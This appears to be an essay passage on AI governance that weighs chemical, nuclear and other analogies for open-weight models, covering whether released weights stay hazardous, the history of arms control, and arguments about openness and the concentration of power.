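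The danger from a weapon need not last as long as the knowledge of how to make it, because making one also takes materials, equipment and practical skill. Frank, in *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, counts these among the hard limits on chemical and biological weapons. *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 report by the US government agency NTIA, likewise suggests that knowing how to design such a weapon may not be the highest barrier to having one.

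A textbook leaves all the work to the reader, but a model can answer follow-up questions, correct a beginner's mistakes and, in hacking, carry out the attack. The textbook comparison therefore suits biology, where people still have to do the physical work, much better than hacking.

AI Frontiers adds that training more physicists also makes it easier for countries to acquire weapons of mass destruction, yet nobody regulates physics degrees as weapons. This is a fair warning against treating every useful skill as a threat. But a physicist takes years to train and can refuse to help, while anyone with the hardware can start a hundred copies of a model in an afternoon.

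### Whether analogies help policy

Maas finds that metaphors influence a technology at every stage, from what research attracts support to how judges apply old laws. In a 2011 experiment, people who read about crime as a "beast" favoured tougher law enforcement, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health. Law enforcement was still the more popular answer in both groups. The term "persistent agent" might similarly push readers towards bans, though the experiment did not test this.

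The 55 analogies include AI as a weapon of mass destruction and as a toxin that pollutes public information, but none concerns how long a released chemical lasts. The Institute for Law & AI's review recommends that people notice when they are using an analogy and consider what another would suggest. It does not recommend abandoning analogies, which people would probably use anyway. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) argues that established metaphors are hard to dislodge even after people widely recognise their faults, so an early choice of analogy can be hard to undo.

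Gibbons thinks the analogy with nuclear weapons has prevailed over the others. She finds it useful as a warning about giving individuals enormous responsibility, since the heads of a few companies decide which models to release. AI Frontiers considers it a poor basis for policy, because nuclear controls work like an export cartel, in which a few countries withhold something that others cannot get elsewhere, and AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium. Copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, would then take effort away from more practical regulation.

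Hatz answers that failed policies are also worth studying. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that a rival is unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This lesson is about how governments behave, so it holds even though chips are not much like uranium.

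Less research supports the case for learning from chemical weapons. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested studying how governments handled dangerous chemicals, including where they failed. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) included the Chemical Weapons Convention among its case studies. Research on treaties can show how countries check on one another, but it provides no evidence about whether the idea of persistence improves decisions on open weights.

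Klyman and Piliero look for examples where countries kept a dangerous capability but agreed to limit its use. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi pledged not to steal intellectual property through hacking, although neither country could take away the other's ability to do so. Such an agreement suits published weights because it does not depend on getting them back. But it would bind governments, and many of the people who misuse open models are criminals.

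### Whether weapon comparisons prejudge openness

Frank objects that the principal threat to open models "derives from perception, not reality". He fears that talk of catastrophe will lead to a licensing system that effectively closes every model. If biological weapons are the worry, he wants Congress to strengthen biosecurity directly. His objection applies especially to a comparison with chemical agents, because calling a model "contamination" implies that it does harm and no good before anyone has measured either.

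A comparison that considers only hazards can also miss the main reason for publishing models. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing the concentration of power, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter with more than 270 signatories by 3 August, warns that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

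Yet we can ask how long a released model stays hazardous without calling it a weapon. The letter acknowledges that released weights are beyond the developer's control and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. Axios reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and a prominent sceptic of powerful open models, makes much the same point. Many of the signatories sell chips, hosting or products built on open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. Because their commercial interests are opposed, their agreement that a release is irreversible is fairly strong evidence that it is.

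The vocabulary is harder to defend. Asking how long the effects of a release last, instead of how long the agent persists, addresses the same issue and leaves room for good effects. Supporters of openness use a comparison that is also loaded when they liken open models to open-source software such as Linux. According to Lawfare, this comparison is less convincing than it first seems because open models are much less open than the name suggests. Calling AI simply a tool isn't neutral either. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) argues that policies built on that idea overlook how AI systems shape society in ways that no single person controls.

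Alexander, who is neutral on open weights, would rather wait than campaign for a ban. In his view, governments dislike preparing for a threat but react strongly to the first serious harm, and closed models are about six months ahead, which gives some warning. But a ban after an attack would stop new releases while leaving downloaded copies working. That may be tolerable for hacking, because defenders can still patch, but it is much riskier for biological attacks. Alexander acknowledges that such attacks are rare and AI is improving quickly, so a very large attack might come without a smaller one first as a warning.
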